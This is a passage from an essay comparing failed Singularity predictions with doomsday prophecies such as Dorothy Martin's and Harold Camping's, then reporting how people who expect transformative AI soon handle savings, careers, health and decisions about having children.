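He then asked what people should do in such a world. He thought long-term planning was close to impractical if a Singularity was coming, but that planning more than fifty years ahead might matter a great deal if it wasn't. He sketched three scenarios: a return to nuclear confrontation, a golden age with a smaller and richer population, and a cycle of collapses and recoveries. He feared the cycle was much more plausible than the golden age. He recommended research into longer lives, partly because people who expect to be alive in 500 years would take the distant future seriously. He also wanted self-sufficient settlements in space and, before anything else, cheaper rockets. He did not change his forecast, and he repeated it in 2010.

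The talk is useful mainly because Vinge listed signs that the forecast was failing, which believers could have checked every few years. Those signs could have been present in 2026, but they are not, as AI companies are competing for the fastest hardware they can buy.

### *When Prophecy Fails*

A famous psychology study predicts a very different reaction from Sotala's or Vinge's. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter argued that when a prediction fails, deeply committed believers who have each other's support will believe more strongly and try harder to convert others. They reasoned that it hurts to hold a belief while knowing that events have contradicted it, but giving it up is also painful for someone who has sacrificed a lot for it, and new converts make it feel more plausible. Festinger developed this into the theory of cognitive dissonance,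 the discomfort of holding ideas that conflict.

Festinger and his colleagues drew their evidence from a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife in suburban Chicago who believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. She announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group, pretending to be believers. No saucer came. Early on the 21st, Martin received a message that the flood had been cancelled because the group had spread so much light. Her followers, who had been turning reporters away, began telephoning the newspapers. The psychologists took this as proof of their theory.

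Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared the book with the researchers' notes, which an archive in Michigan had recently unsealed. He found that the group had been recruiting all year. Charles Laughead, a doctor and Martin's most important follower, had published her warnings in a magazine and was planning a book of her teachings. Members tried hard to win over some visiting teenage boys, telling them that they were among only 144,000 people who would be saved. Festinger and his colleagues also counted similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining her beliefs to a man selling cemetery plots, and they treated this as part of a period of little recruiting. But when she did much the same with an air force sergeant on 18 December, after the saucers had failed to arrive when expected, they used it as an example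 of how eagerly the group now sought converts.

The researchers also helped cause what they reported. Martin's followers believed that Riecken had a special spiritual rank and called him Brother Henry. On the night of the 20th he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain the saucers' absence and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken confessed to doubts and asked for help. Laughead replied that he had "cut every bridge" and said "I can't afford to doubt", which sounds like a perfect illustration of the theory. Riecken went back in and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened at once and wrote the message about the cancelled flood. Another observer pretended that she too received messages from space.

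Afterwards the group broke up. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been taken up instead. Martin later taught as Sister Thedra, and her followers filled 24 volumes with her messages, but she did not defend the 1954 prediction in any of them.

### What is left of the claim?

Kelly is persuasive about the recruiting and the interference, but less so when he writes that Martin recanted. She explained that she had never meant a physical rescue, which is rewriting the prediction and close to what Festinger's theory predicts. Martin and the Laugheads also went on believing in messages from space for years. Kelly sets this aside because Festinger's claim was about the prophecy itself. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, replies that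 their commitment to those beliefs deepened after the failure and that Kelly should have paid more attention to this. Gulyas agrees that there were ethical problems, but thinks they weaken the idea of cognitive dissonance less than Kelly does.

The theory has other problems, though. Psychologists have often tested it by having people write an essay against their own opinion. If the theory is right, people who feel they chose to write the essay should change their minds more than people who were told to. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* reports that a large study across many laboratories did not find this effect of choice. That result counts against one standard test, but it doesn't settle whether people ever defend a belief because it would hurt to drop it.

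Other researchers looked for the pattern in religious groups and mostly failed to find it. Kelly lists a Pentecostal group that did not recruit more after a predicted apocalypse failed to occur, a Baha'i group that lost members and enthusiasm, and two studies in which Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less after a failed date. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, Kelly (2025) argues that the most common outcome is that the group ends. He thinks scholars had missed this because groups that survive are easier to find and study. He also argues that groups do better if they base a prophecy on a source many people accept, such as the Bible, than if they rely on one leader's revelations.

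A much weaker claim still holds. Some believers hold on for a while, especially to the general outlook behind the prediction, and they may reinterpret what they had expected, but they don't normally become more fervent. This fits the transhumanists fairly well. Sotala kept his view that AI was important but dropped the identity, and the Singularity Institute kept its concern with superhuman AI but reversed its plans. Neither insisted more loudly that 2008 had been right. Kelly's warning about survivors applies to the transhumanists' memoirs too.

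### Five dollars now or five hundred later

Festinger's team had to judge people's beliefs from what they said in front of one another and to researchers posing as fellow believers. An experiment in 2011 instead tested belief through choices about money. Harold Camping, a Californian radio preacher, had calculated from the Bible that the end of the world would begin on 21 May 2011. Shortly before that date, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues offered some of his followers either a small payment immediately or a larger one after 21 May (*The economics of faith*, 2016).

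About fifty people chose between $5 immediately and a payment of up to $500 in four weeks. The comparison group was Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ to return but did not accept Camping's date. Their church grew out of the followers of William Miller, who had expected Christ in 1844. Like most people, the Adventists were willing to wait for a modest amount extra. Nearly all of Camping's followers took the $5, even when the alternative was $500.

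Believers who preferred $5 today to $500 in four weeks must have been more than 99% sure that money would be worthless by then. At a probability of exactly 99%, the later payment would be worth $5 on average. Even someone impatient enough to value a payment in four weeks at half as much as cash today would have to be more than 98% sure.

Asking people whether they believe in a date is a poorer test, because they can say yes without giving up any money, and doing so may please the rest of the congregation. A follower who privately doubted Camping could have taken the $500 offer and lost only $5 if Camping was right. The study included Adventists to rule out other reasons for taking the $5. If the Californian churchgoers in the study were all very impatient, or all suspected that the economists would never pay, the Adventists should have taken the $5 too.

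The results don't prove that the followers reached their view by weighing evidence. Augenblick and colleagues describe faith as a "demand for beliefs", following Pascal's argument that believing in God is worthwhile because the possible reward is infinite. A person who thinks God rewards faith has a reason to keep believing no matter how much money they lose, so $500 might not be enough to change their choice. The sample was also small, and it included only followers willing to talk to economists in the last weeks before the date.

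When 21 May passed, Camping said that a spiritual judgement had happened and that the physical end would come on 21 October. In 2012 he admitted he had been wrong and stopped predicting dates. Transhumanists also reacted in both of these ways, but Camping did so within a year because his dates were exact and had drawn national attention.

Nobody ran such an experiment on the Extropians, and it would have been much harder. In 2001 Yudkowsky's range ended in 2020, so the later payment would have had to come about twenty years after the first. At 7% a year, $5 grows to about $19 in that time. Someone who chose $5 immediately over $15 in 2021 might therefore have done so because they could earn more by investing it, whatever they believed about the Singularity.

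### Rideau's loan

François-René Rideau had a similar idea ten years before the experiment. In May 2001, Curt Adams's question about 125% mortgages reminded Rideau of a Jehovah's Witness who had told him that the end of the world was near. Rideau wrote that next time he would like to offer such a person a high-interest loan, with repayments starting only after a few decades, well past the latest date the borrower expected the world to end.

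For a sincere believer this is free money. Rideau foresaw three difficulties. The borrower might consider the deal dishonest or a form of gambling, the borrower might be unable or unwilling to repay, and a court might cancel the contract as a fraud. He suggested disguising the money as something else to overcome the first difficulty, but had no answer to the other two. The plan also reminded him of Hanson's enthusiasm for betting markets, and he asked how to make it cheap enough to bet on more subjects.

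There is no sign that Rideau ever made the loan. It would have worked just as well on a Singularity believer, including one who expected a good outcome, because a small debt would be easy to repay if everyone became rich.

### Betting on the end of the world

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, who thought Yudkowsky's fear of AI fanciful, made almost the same deal with him. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that is not aligned with human values has not ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2017). Caplan wins if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth" on that date, or if someone in control of an AI used it to end the world on purpose. Yudkowsky can't avoid paying by arguing that the world is a simulation, and if he dies, an heir who inherits more than $200 from him must pay.

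Yudkowsky has to receive the money first because, if he is right, there will be nobody to pay him afterwards and nothing to buy. Caplan therefore pays the $100 in advance and gets it back with a profit if the world does not end. This leaves Caplan with the risk that Rideau noticed. One reader of his post doubted that either man would remember to settle in 2030. Another thought Yudkowsky's ability to pay might depend on how devoted he was to his forecast, presumably because people who expect the end have less reason to save.

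The price lets us estimate how likely a believer must think doom is for the deal to be worth taking. Suppose that, apart from any risk of doom, a person values money 2% less for each year of waiting. If the world were certain to survive, the promise to pay $200 in thirteen years would cost about $155 in today's terms. Making that promise in exchange for $100 is worthwhile only if the person puts the chance of having to pay below about 65%, and therefore the chance of doom above about 35%.

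But accepting the bet doesn't prove that someone is so pessimistic. Caplan saw it mainly as a bet that interest rates after inflation would stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could have doubled his $100 without Yudkowsky. The economist Scott Sumner commented that, apart from its value as a public debate, it was just a loan. He was right. However sure of doom Yudkowsky was, a $100 bank loan at 3% above inflation would have been a better deal. He would owe about $147 in 2030 instead of $200, and the end of the world would cancel that debt as well.

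Yudkowsky joked that he also wanted to exploit Caplan's winning streak by having him bet on the world's survival. Yudkowsky himself had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, by betting against AlphaGo and against Donald Trump. He wrote in the comments that the bet with Caplan did not necessarily represent a strong opinion about 2030, but that survival until then had seemed the most he could reasonably ask for.

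Two later bets copied the arrangement. Both are with Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development.

| Believer | Paid in advance | Owed if people survive | When | Yearly return after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 2030 | About 5.5% |
| Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000, to the group PauseAI | €20,000 | January 2028 | About 20% |
| Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | 2030 | At least 19% |

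*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes the largest bet and puts the risk of human extinction at one in ten million a year. Colbourn's terms are much better evidence of belief than Yudkowsky's, because few people with a decent credit record would agree to pay 20% above inflation unless they thought they might never have to. But the money in the 2024 bet went to a cause he supports, which may have mattered to him as much as the odds.

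The economist Caplan (2026) writes in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he has never met anyone who expects AI to kill everyone and claims to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years. He thinks believers obviously would if they took their own view seriously. But they may want to spend those years trying to prevent the disaster, and most are not certain it will happen. Someone who gives doom even a 50% chance would still have a 50% chance of having to repay the debt.

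### Was it a religion?

Critics inside the movement were comparing belief in the Singularity to religion by 1996. That year a member of the Extropians list warned that the idea could lead to "cultishness, and passivity", and insisted that there was no heaven and would be no Singularity. In 2001 Rideau, a list member, compared the list's predictions to those of Christian sects. Sandberg agreed and added that a glorious future distracts people from the present and then blinds them to its details. He called the claim that nobody can know anything beyond the Singularity an excuse for lazy thinking.

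Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer who did not share the belief, attacked what he called "cybernetic totalism", the view that people and everything else are best understood as patterns of information. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) wrote that this view led many of his friends and colleagues to expect "an eschatological cataclysm in our lifetimes" (one like the end of the world in religion), perhaps in about 2020. He argued that believers were thinking of the ideal computers of theory, while real ones break down for obscure reasons and are hard to improve. Humans would have to write the software that started the process, and he saw no evidence that they could. He also thought the belief was already making programmers tolerate bad software.

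Lanier was right to doubt the 2020 date, but he was wrong to call the whole enterprise of AI an intellectual mistake, and nobody could defend his remark about software today as confidently as he did in 2000. So he could not have worked out from the comparison with religion alone which parts of the forecast would fail.

Yudkowsky rejected the label in his message of December 1996. He said he could understand why his views looked like religious ecstasy, but that they came from his experience of how hard it is to imagine a mind cleverer than one's own, not from the tradition of the Apocalypse. He also denied that they made anyone passive, since he wanted people to create greater-than-human minds as soon as possible. That is a good answer, and what he did over the next few years supports it. But he weakened his case by telling the list that he had "looked into the Beyond" and that anyone he called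 wrong was almost certainly wrong. Other members could not check such an insight, which makes it rather like the personal revelations in Kelly's study.

Samantha Atkins had accepted part of Sandberg's criticism, but she thought the religious theme resonated because people really were approaching "literally the end of the world as we know it".

Both kinds of believer expected a total transformation, usually soon, that would end death and scarcity for those who lived to see it. Both felt that ordinary plans mattered less than preparing for the event. Sotala admitted that he had counted on AI to cure his own unhappiness, which shows that the hope could meet some of the same emotional needs as a religion.

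Singularity believers differed from Martin's and Camping's followers in how they held their belief. Martin and Camping each gave their followers a day, while Vinge gave a range of 25 years and Leitl gave a peak with a long tail. Doubters in Martin's group tended to leave, but Adams, Rideau and Hanson argued with believers on the Extropians list for years and nobody regarded them as enemies. A Singularity forecast can also become more or less likely from one year to the next as the price of computing and the abilities of AI systems change, whereas laboratory results have no bearing on a preacher's calculations. Someone in 2026 who still expects a Singularity may therefore have good reasons that nobody had in 2001.

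The wide ranges also had a disadvantage, because someone who expects the Singularity between 2005 and 2030 can go twenty years without having to reconsider, and can then add another ten. Camping's followers, by contrast, learned on 22 May that he was wrong. People who predict a wide range can learn from evidence that they are wrong only if they decide beforehand what would count against their prediction. Yudkowsky did this in 1996 by making 2035 his outer limit, and Vinge did it in his 2007 talk.

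## How are people who expect transformative AI soon arranging their lives now?

Most people who have written since the early 2020s about expecting transformative AI soon still work, save and raise children much as they did before. They may save a little less, spend more on things they enjoy, or move into work connected with AI. A few have made bigger changes. The president of MIRI does not save for retirement, a student left MIT because she feared she would not live to graduate, and a father put off having a second child. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. These people have short timelines, meaning they expect it within about ten years, or at least think it could come that soon. Many of them fear that it will kill everyone, so they worry more about how long they will live than about how rich they will be.

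### Who has stopped saving?

The best-documented case is Nate Soares, who runs MIRI. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) describes a podcast conversation that autumn in which Soares told Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, that he does not save for retirement. He still has the 401(k) he opened when he worked at Google, but has paid nothing into it for ten years. When Thompson asked whether he thought there was more than a 50% chance that humans would be gone in ten years, Soares said that was how it looked to him.

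The ten years are weaker evidence than they seem. Americans pay into a 401(k) through their employer, and Soares left Google for MIRI in 2014, so his payments to that account would have ended around then whatever he believed. His statement that he does not save now is better evidence. He compared his confidence to watching someone play chess against Magnus Carlsen, where he would be sure who would win but not which piece would deliver checkmate.

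In the simple savings model, someone with a 50% chance of dying within ten years still saves two-thirds of the normal amount, so those odds alone would not justify saving nothing. But the value of a pension depends on the chance of reaching old age, which Soares must think is lower than his chance of surviving the next ten years. He also said that disaster is not inevitable and that he does everything he can to prevent it. If he succeeds, he will need the money in old age. Gioino does not mention what else Soares owns.

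In August 2025, *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, an article in *The Atlantic* (Wong, 2025), had already reported on AI safety researchers who, like Soares, were not saving for retirement.

Elon Musk gives the same advice for the opposite reason. He predicted that AI would create so much wealth that in a decade or two nobody would need to save for retirement, much as Christine Peterson had said of nanotechnology twenty years earlier. In *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, a Bloomberg column, Schrager (2026) replies that even AI cannot suspend the basic laws of economics. She is optimistic about AI and owns shares through an index fund, so she expects to gain if Musk is right about growth. Musk's own finances don't test his prediction, because he would not need a pension in any case.

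People with ordinary incomes have described their choices on forums. In *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, an Effective Altruism Forum thread from around the time OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, one person said they had opted out of workplace pension schemes. Many employers contribute to these schemes, so opting out may mean giving up part of one's pay as well as a tax advantage.

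Another forum member thought giving up tax-free accounts was a mistake even for someone certain that the world would end by 2030. Americans pay tax on money before putting it in a Roth account and normally pay none on the growth. The member argued that this beats an ordinary savings account because the initial tax is the same and the saver can still withdraw the money at any time. This is true of contributions to an individual Roth account, but withdrawing the growth early usually means paying tax and a penalty. The member added that first-time buyers could withdraw money from retirement accounts for a house without the usual 10% penalty. Someone else pointed out that this exemption covers only $10,000 and applies to individual accounts, not 401(k)s.

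### Saving less, and saving more

More people in these discussions describe saving less than stopping altogether. One used to save 70% of their income and is now happy with 30% to 50%, because they think it quite possible that transformative AI will arrive within ten years and can't see how their savings rate would matter if it did. Even 30% is far more than most people save. Another's timeline shortened by about twenty years over a few months, which they compared to a terminal diagnosis. They sought counselling and took antidepressants, which helped. They still save for retirement, but spend more freely and throw more parties for the people they love.

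*How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, a LessWrong thread from about 2022, has similar reports. A programmer who was once fanatical about early retirement had accepted "enormous quality of life hits" to save as much as possible, and now spends more. This was partly because of AI and partly because they had taken time off during the pandemic and found that not working was no fun. Someone else had planned to earn money, retire early and then do something useful for AI safety. When their timeline shortened, they considered skipping the first two steps, but the idea made them anxious, so they kept working towards a nest egg. They were also planning a trip to Thailand they had always wanted to take.

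Some people save because they expect AI to take their jobs. A recently qualified doctor in India wrote in the LessWrong thread that he was more likely than not to be dead by his forties, but he still wanted enough money to live on if AI put people out of work for years before it became superhuman. He reasoned that if superhuman AI came quickly, it would either fix everything or kill everyone, and his savings would not matter. He would need money only if progress was slow, so he planned for that. He also hoped to become a citizen of a rich country within seven years, because he doubted that India could afford to support people who lost their work to machines.

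The doctor's argument works well for someone who does not mind saving. He said he would probably do the same kind of job either way, and joked that his parents would disown him if he stopped working. For the early-retirement fanatic, saving had meant years of discomfort. If the world ends soon, anyone who saved that hard will have given up pleasures for nothing, so the fast scenarios do matter to the decision to save.

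The question came up again on LessWrong on 18 November 2026, when Annapurna (2026) asked in *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* whether anyone had stopped saving, cut their working hours or started on a list of things to do before superintelligence arrives. The first two people to reply had done none of these. StanislavKrym argued that if AI creates a permanent underclass of people who own nothing and can't earn money, those who see it coming have a reason to keep their savings. He also saw no point in hurrying through a list of experiences unless AI was going to take one of them away. Ustice was trying to be more careful with money, to get through a strange period that might follow even if things went well.

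### Quitting a job, or a degree

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. He accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control.

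Hubinger was leading a team at Anthropic when he spoke, and Coxon was leaving the company, so two people with similar fears about the same employer had made opposite career choices. Coxon had written that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He objected to taking part, and someone who expected the danger much later could object to that too. Coxon contacted Soares a day or two before resigning, and Soares suggested that he consider organising his colleagues instead. Gioino quotes Soares as "super glad that he ignored my advice".

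Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023 and later left, gave a reason that depends much more on when AGI arrives. She was concerned that she "might not be alive to graduate because of AGI", according to a 2025 *Forbes* report retold in Futurism's *AGI In the Sky*. On the usual four-year schedule, she would have graduated in 2027. She thought that most of the ways people were working towards AGI would end in extinction. The *Forbes* report also covered students leaving Harvard.

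Hubinger's and Soares's figures give some idea of how large that risk might be. If the chance of extinction is 10% over ten years and the danger is the same every year, a student starting a four-year degree has about a 4% chance of dying from AI before finishing. At 50% over ten years, the chance is about 24%. So even on odds close to Soares's, a student who enrols today would probably live to graduate, unless most of the danger comes in the first few years. But someone who thinks people will determine before 2030 how AI turns out may want to spend the years until then working on the problem, and a four-year degree would use up most of them.

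Several forum members had changed their work for reasons like that. A particle physicist was moving into alignment research, motivated partly by altruism and partly by "not wanting me and my social circle to die". One person had dropped projects that seemed too slow or too indirectly related to AI. A parent who expected AI to kill either their children or their grandchildren, and wanted them to die of old age instead, hoped to find a way into AI safety. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread, someone else kept the same career because they did not think they could do anything very useful, but gave money to AI organisations for the first time.

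The Indian doctor chose medicine before his timeline shortened. As a student he expected mass unemployment in the 2030s and human-level AI in the 2040s or 2050s, so he wanted a profession that machines would take over late. He avoided surgery and radiology, where computers already read images well. He thought psychiatry was safer because patients want a human. When forecasts put human-level AI sooner, he also ruled out specialist training that takes more than ten years. These choices would be reasonable for someone who expected only ordinary automation.

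Two people in the LessWrong thread drew opposite conclusions about writing fiction. The programmer who had given up early retirement began to write short stories, believing that human writers would soon be obsolete and that this was the last chance to produce something worth reading. The doctor had once hoped to write a novel but now thought it would be a waste of time, because he could think of quicker ways to enjoy himself and earn money.

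### Does anyone live by their stated date?

In a February 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are you living in accordance with your stated AI timelines?*, CyrilB quoted a claim that AI risk had become a matter of self-preservation, because AI might kill "me and everyone I love" quite soon, and asked what living by that belief looked like. Nithin Ravi replied that he tried to make his altruistic decisions with near-term AGI in mind, but wondered what it would mean to live fully in accordance with the claim.

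Jeff Kaufman, a programmer who works on detecting new pathogens, separates his work from his private life in a similar way. In *Personal AI Planning*, he writes that there could be serious changes in the next two to five years, and he plans for them at work. He wants a detection system in place quickly because AI makes it easier for an attacker to design a dangerous pathogen. He also takes into account that AI will speed up the computing side of his project more than the partnerships it depends on, and that it will make past data more valuable.

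In his personal life he has mostly ignored the forecast. He looked at historical returns and utility prices when he decided to buy more solar panels but not a heat pump. He books performances at dances a year or more ahead, saves for retirement, and is raising his children for what he calls "the world of the recent past". He admits that from one point of view this makes no sense.

A person can fully believe a forecast and still reasonably change only a few decisions because of it. A forecast of serious change within five years gives Kaufman a reason to hurry with pathogen detection, because he can see what would help and delay might be disastrous. It does not help him choose a heating system, because the change might make electricity much cheaper or much more expensive, or it might kill him. Without knowing which, he has little to go on except past prices.

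### Health and peace of mind

Kurzweil's plan of staying healthy until medicine can cure ageing makes sense for someone who expects AI to bring the cure, but people who expect AI to kill them have less reason to look after their health. A 34-year-old in the Effective Altruism Forum thread stopped buying longevity supplements, which would have taken decades to show any effect. Another member eats slightly less carefully. The LessWrong member who was planning the trip to Thailand decided that serious long-term health planning was not worth the effort, but found that too much unhealthy food made them feel worse straight away.

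That person also stopped worrying about dying of Covid or in a car. James Miller had predicted that believers would buy safer cars, but he assumed that they looked forward to the Singularity.

One Effective Altruism Forum member is still as interested in longevity as before, mainly in case AI progress slows down, and thinks that protecting the brains of ageing AI researchers might help people stay in control of AI. On LessWrong, one member saw no point in cryonics because they expected everyone to be dead soon, while another thought there was a decent argument that it now mattered more.

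For some the main effect was distress. One person's middle estimate of the time left until advanced AI fell by more than half, and their insomnia became much worse for several months. The thought of living to see AI arrive didn't comfort them, because if it went badly they would be there when it destroyed everyone they loved. Another person spent weeks in a daze after reading Yudkowsky's 2022 post about dying with dignity. They calmed down by reasoning that they had expected to die in about fifty years anyway, and that twenty still felt like a very long time. They also decided they would accept a 90% chance of death in twenty years in return for a 10% chance of living in a utopia for ever, though they recognised that none of this reasoning helped humanity.

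People suffer these harms whether or not the forecast is right. The harms are easy to miss in a discussion of savings and careers, because people can be miserable for months without changing anything an outsider would notice.

### Whether to have children

Some parents with no connection to these forums now share the fear. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), a CNN report published about three weeks after Coxon's resignation, opens with Molly Kinder walking home after taking her children to elementary school. She stopped when she read posts in which AI insiders warned of human extinction. Her reaction doesn't show that she changed her family's plans.

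One member of the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that he and his wife put a second child "on hold indefinitely" in 2020, when he began to expect transformative AI much sooner. They both really wanted the child and could have had one by the time he wrote, and he said that the situation "sucks". He gave no other reason for the delay. His case is much clearer than any from the Extropians list, where the people who wrote about not having children had medical reasons or did not want them.

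In the same thread, a parent described spending two-thirds of their time in San Francisco for work while their spouse and child lived in Boston. If they had still expected transformative AI to be thirty years away, as they did in 2019, they would probably have settled in Boston, even if it made them somewhat less productive. This kind of loss is easy to overlook because the family already exists and the arrangement can be changed, but the parent can't get back the time spent away from a young child.

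Others have decided against having children. A reader who commented on the LessWrong copy of *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* did not plan to have any because they would not want a child of theirs to die early. The reader denied that the reason was a better career or a chance to contribute to AI safety. Yudkowsky's old argument about the influence a person can have before the Singularity would not persuade this reader, whose concern is for the child.

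The Indian doctor considered the same danger and reached the opposite decision. He intends to marry and have children, although he thinks they will probably die in childhood. He reasoned that if a falling turtle had killed him at five, he would still rather have lived than not, so a short life can be worth having. He would reconsider if living standards were visibly collapsing with no hope of recovery.

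His argument treats the length of a life as the only thing that changes. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Mourning a life without AI* objected to the comparison with parents in earlier centuries, who also had children when lives were short. According to the commenter, those parents believed that nobody could live much longer than the old people they knew, and they expected their children to grow up and have children of their own unless illness or an accident killed them. The commenter thought it would feel like a cruel joke to discover that one's parents had expected otherwise. This overstates the contrast, because for most of history roughly half of all children died before adulthood, and parents knew it. But those parents could still hope that any particular child would survive and that the family would go on, which a parent who expects everyone to die at once cannot.

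In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, Julia Wise, who has long been active in effective altruism and is married to Kaufman, writes about the three children she already has. She describes a twilight in which she can't tell whether things are about to get much darker or much brighter. She mostly pictures her children going to college and having jobs, "but with better phones". She finds it harder to imagine the alternatives, which include AI killing or disabling many people, a period of war and pandemics, and a utopia where some people live as uploads. *The Techno Optimist's Guide to Future-Proofing Your Child* (Wallace, 2025) opens with Wise as an example of a new kind of anxiety among parents.

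Wise also asks whether it is fair to have children at all in such a world. She notes that people have asked this about many dangers, and mentions a friend's parents who consulted their priest about it in the 1980s. Her essay is good evidence of how a worried parent thinks, but weaker evidence that anyone chose to have a child despite a short timeline, because people may already have a family when their forecast changes. The doctor did have a short timeline when he stated his intention, but he had not yet married.

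### How common are these choices?

The cases come from a few interviews and from people who chose to answer a question online. People whose lives have changed are more likely to answer a thread about how shorter timelines have affected them than people who read the same forecasts and carried on as before. The forums' members are also unusual, since few people save 70% of their income, whether or not they expect transformative AI soon.

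National surveys cover ordinary people, but they have mostly measured feelings. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a survey of American adults from 22 to 28 June 2026. Respondents said whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Concern has grown over the years and is still rising among young adults, and more people worry about losing jobs. These answers don't show what people do with their money, because someone concerned about jobs may save more while someone concerned about extinction may save less.

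In August 2025, the American Family Survey asked 3,000 people, chosen to reflect the national population by gender, age, race and other traits, about reasons for limiting the size of a family. According to The Independent (2025), they named finances twice as often as any other reason, and seven in ten agreed that raising children is too expensive, 13 percentage points more than a year earlier. Fear of AI was therefore at most half as common a reason as money. Some people's financial worries may include what AI will do to their pay, but it would be very hard to separate that concern from the cost of housing or childcare.

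AI comes up in conversations about having children as one fear among several. In *Maybe Baby*, Oliver (2026) describes a couple about his own age who would be perfectly happy never to have grandchildren. Their reasons were war, pandemics, climate change, AI and housing that nobody under forty can afford. Oliver has heard this argument more often from people in their late twenties and early thirties, and says climate change comes up a lot. If the couple's children remain childless, nobody will be able to say how much AI influenced the decision.

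To measure how these expectations affect people's decisions, researchers would have to ask a random sample of people when they expect transformative AI to arrive and whether they expect it to go well, then track their savings and family decisions for several years. They would also need to compare people of similar age and income, since a 25-year-old programmer and a 50-year-old nurse differ in many ways besides when they expect transformative AI.

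### Advice from people who remember other forecasts

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and has belonged to the LessWrong community since its early years, gave the best-known advice. *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (Mowshowitz, 2023) recommends living a normal life and warns against drastic, irreversible changes based on a particular prediction. He thinks a normal life is better for people's state of mind, keeps up the friendships and professional connections they depend on, and protects them if the future turns out to be ordinary. He thinks saving for retirement, pursuing a career and having children remain worthwhile across a wide range of futures.

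When he wrote this, Mowshowitz did not think transformative AI was inevitable within a lifetime. He raised the possibility that developers would run out of training data and ways to improve their systems. AI has kept improving rapidly since then, so that reason is weaker now. His other reasons do not depend on transformative AI arriving late, because friends and a steady frame of mind are useful however long a person has.

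His warning about irreversible changes is easier to apply to money than to children. Someone who pauses their retirement savings can start again next year and make up much of the loss. Having a child is irreversible, but waiting eventually becomes irreversible too, and the forum member who postponed his second child can't put it off for another twenty years. Mowshowitz favours having children because he thinks they are valuable in most futures. Someone who fears for the child's future would have to accept that judgement before following his advice.

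Ustice, who lived through the Y2K panic, used numbers to argue for hedging. Someone who sees an 80% chance of being dead in two years still needs a plan for the other 20%, because in that case they have their whole life ahead of them. If they would otherwise live another fifty years, they have two certain years and a 20% chance of 48 more, for an average of 11.6 years. About 83% of those expected years come after the first two. By this measure, even someone who is fairly sure of an early death should give most of their attention to the later years, though they will probably not live to see them. They may still reasonably spend more now, since only the first two years are certain, and Ustice also told people to seize the day as long as they did not ruin things for their future selves.

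The Y2K bug, which threatened to make computers misread dates after 1999, differs from the failed forecasts of the Singularity. Ustice thinks it could have gone badly and did not because software engineers worked hard to fix it. If that is right, the quiet New Year of 2000 did not show that the people who had worried were foolish, although anyone who stockpiled food would still have wasted their money.

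Others recommend planning for a range of dates. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord explains that taking other people's views into account makes his own range a bit wider and moves its middle later, but also makes very early dates more likely. One reader, who had heard an earlier version as a talk, found it "annoyingly helpful" because the main idea was obvious but spelling out its consequences made things clearer. The reader thought it might have sped up an important life decision, but did not say which one.

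A member of the LessWrong thread proposed a rule for planning around uncertain timelines. If transformative AI might come in anything from 10 to 200 years, with 20 most likely, people should do nothing particularly strange yet, but watch for strong signs that it is five to ten years away. Only then should they stop saving for the long term and start spending for the short term. Asked what such a sign would look like, the member had no great answer, but said that machines were still far from human performance at cooking or warehouse work, and that driverless cars were "forever just a few years away". Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, so at least one of those examples is out of date. Like Vinge's wide range, the rule works best for someone who chooses the signs beforehand.

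Wise notes that many groups have wrongly believed that the world was about to end or change completely, and she doesn't want to be "a crackpot who fails to prepare my children" for a fairly normal future. A parent in 1750, she adds, would have been wrong to stop teaching a child blacksmithing or shoemaking, because factories and steam engines took a long time to replace those trades. Someone who thinks the past is a poor guide could accept both examples and reply that AI is spreading much faster than steam engines did. If Kaufman is right to expect serious changes within two to five years, their children will face those changes long before they could have finished learning a trade.
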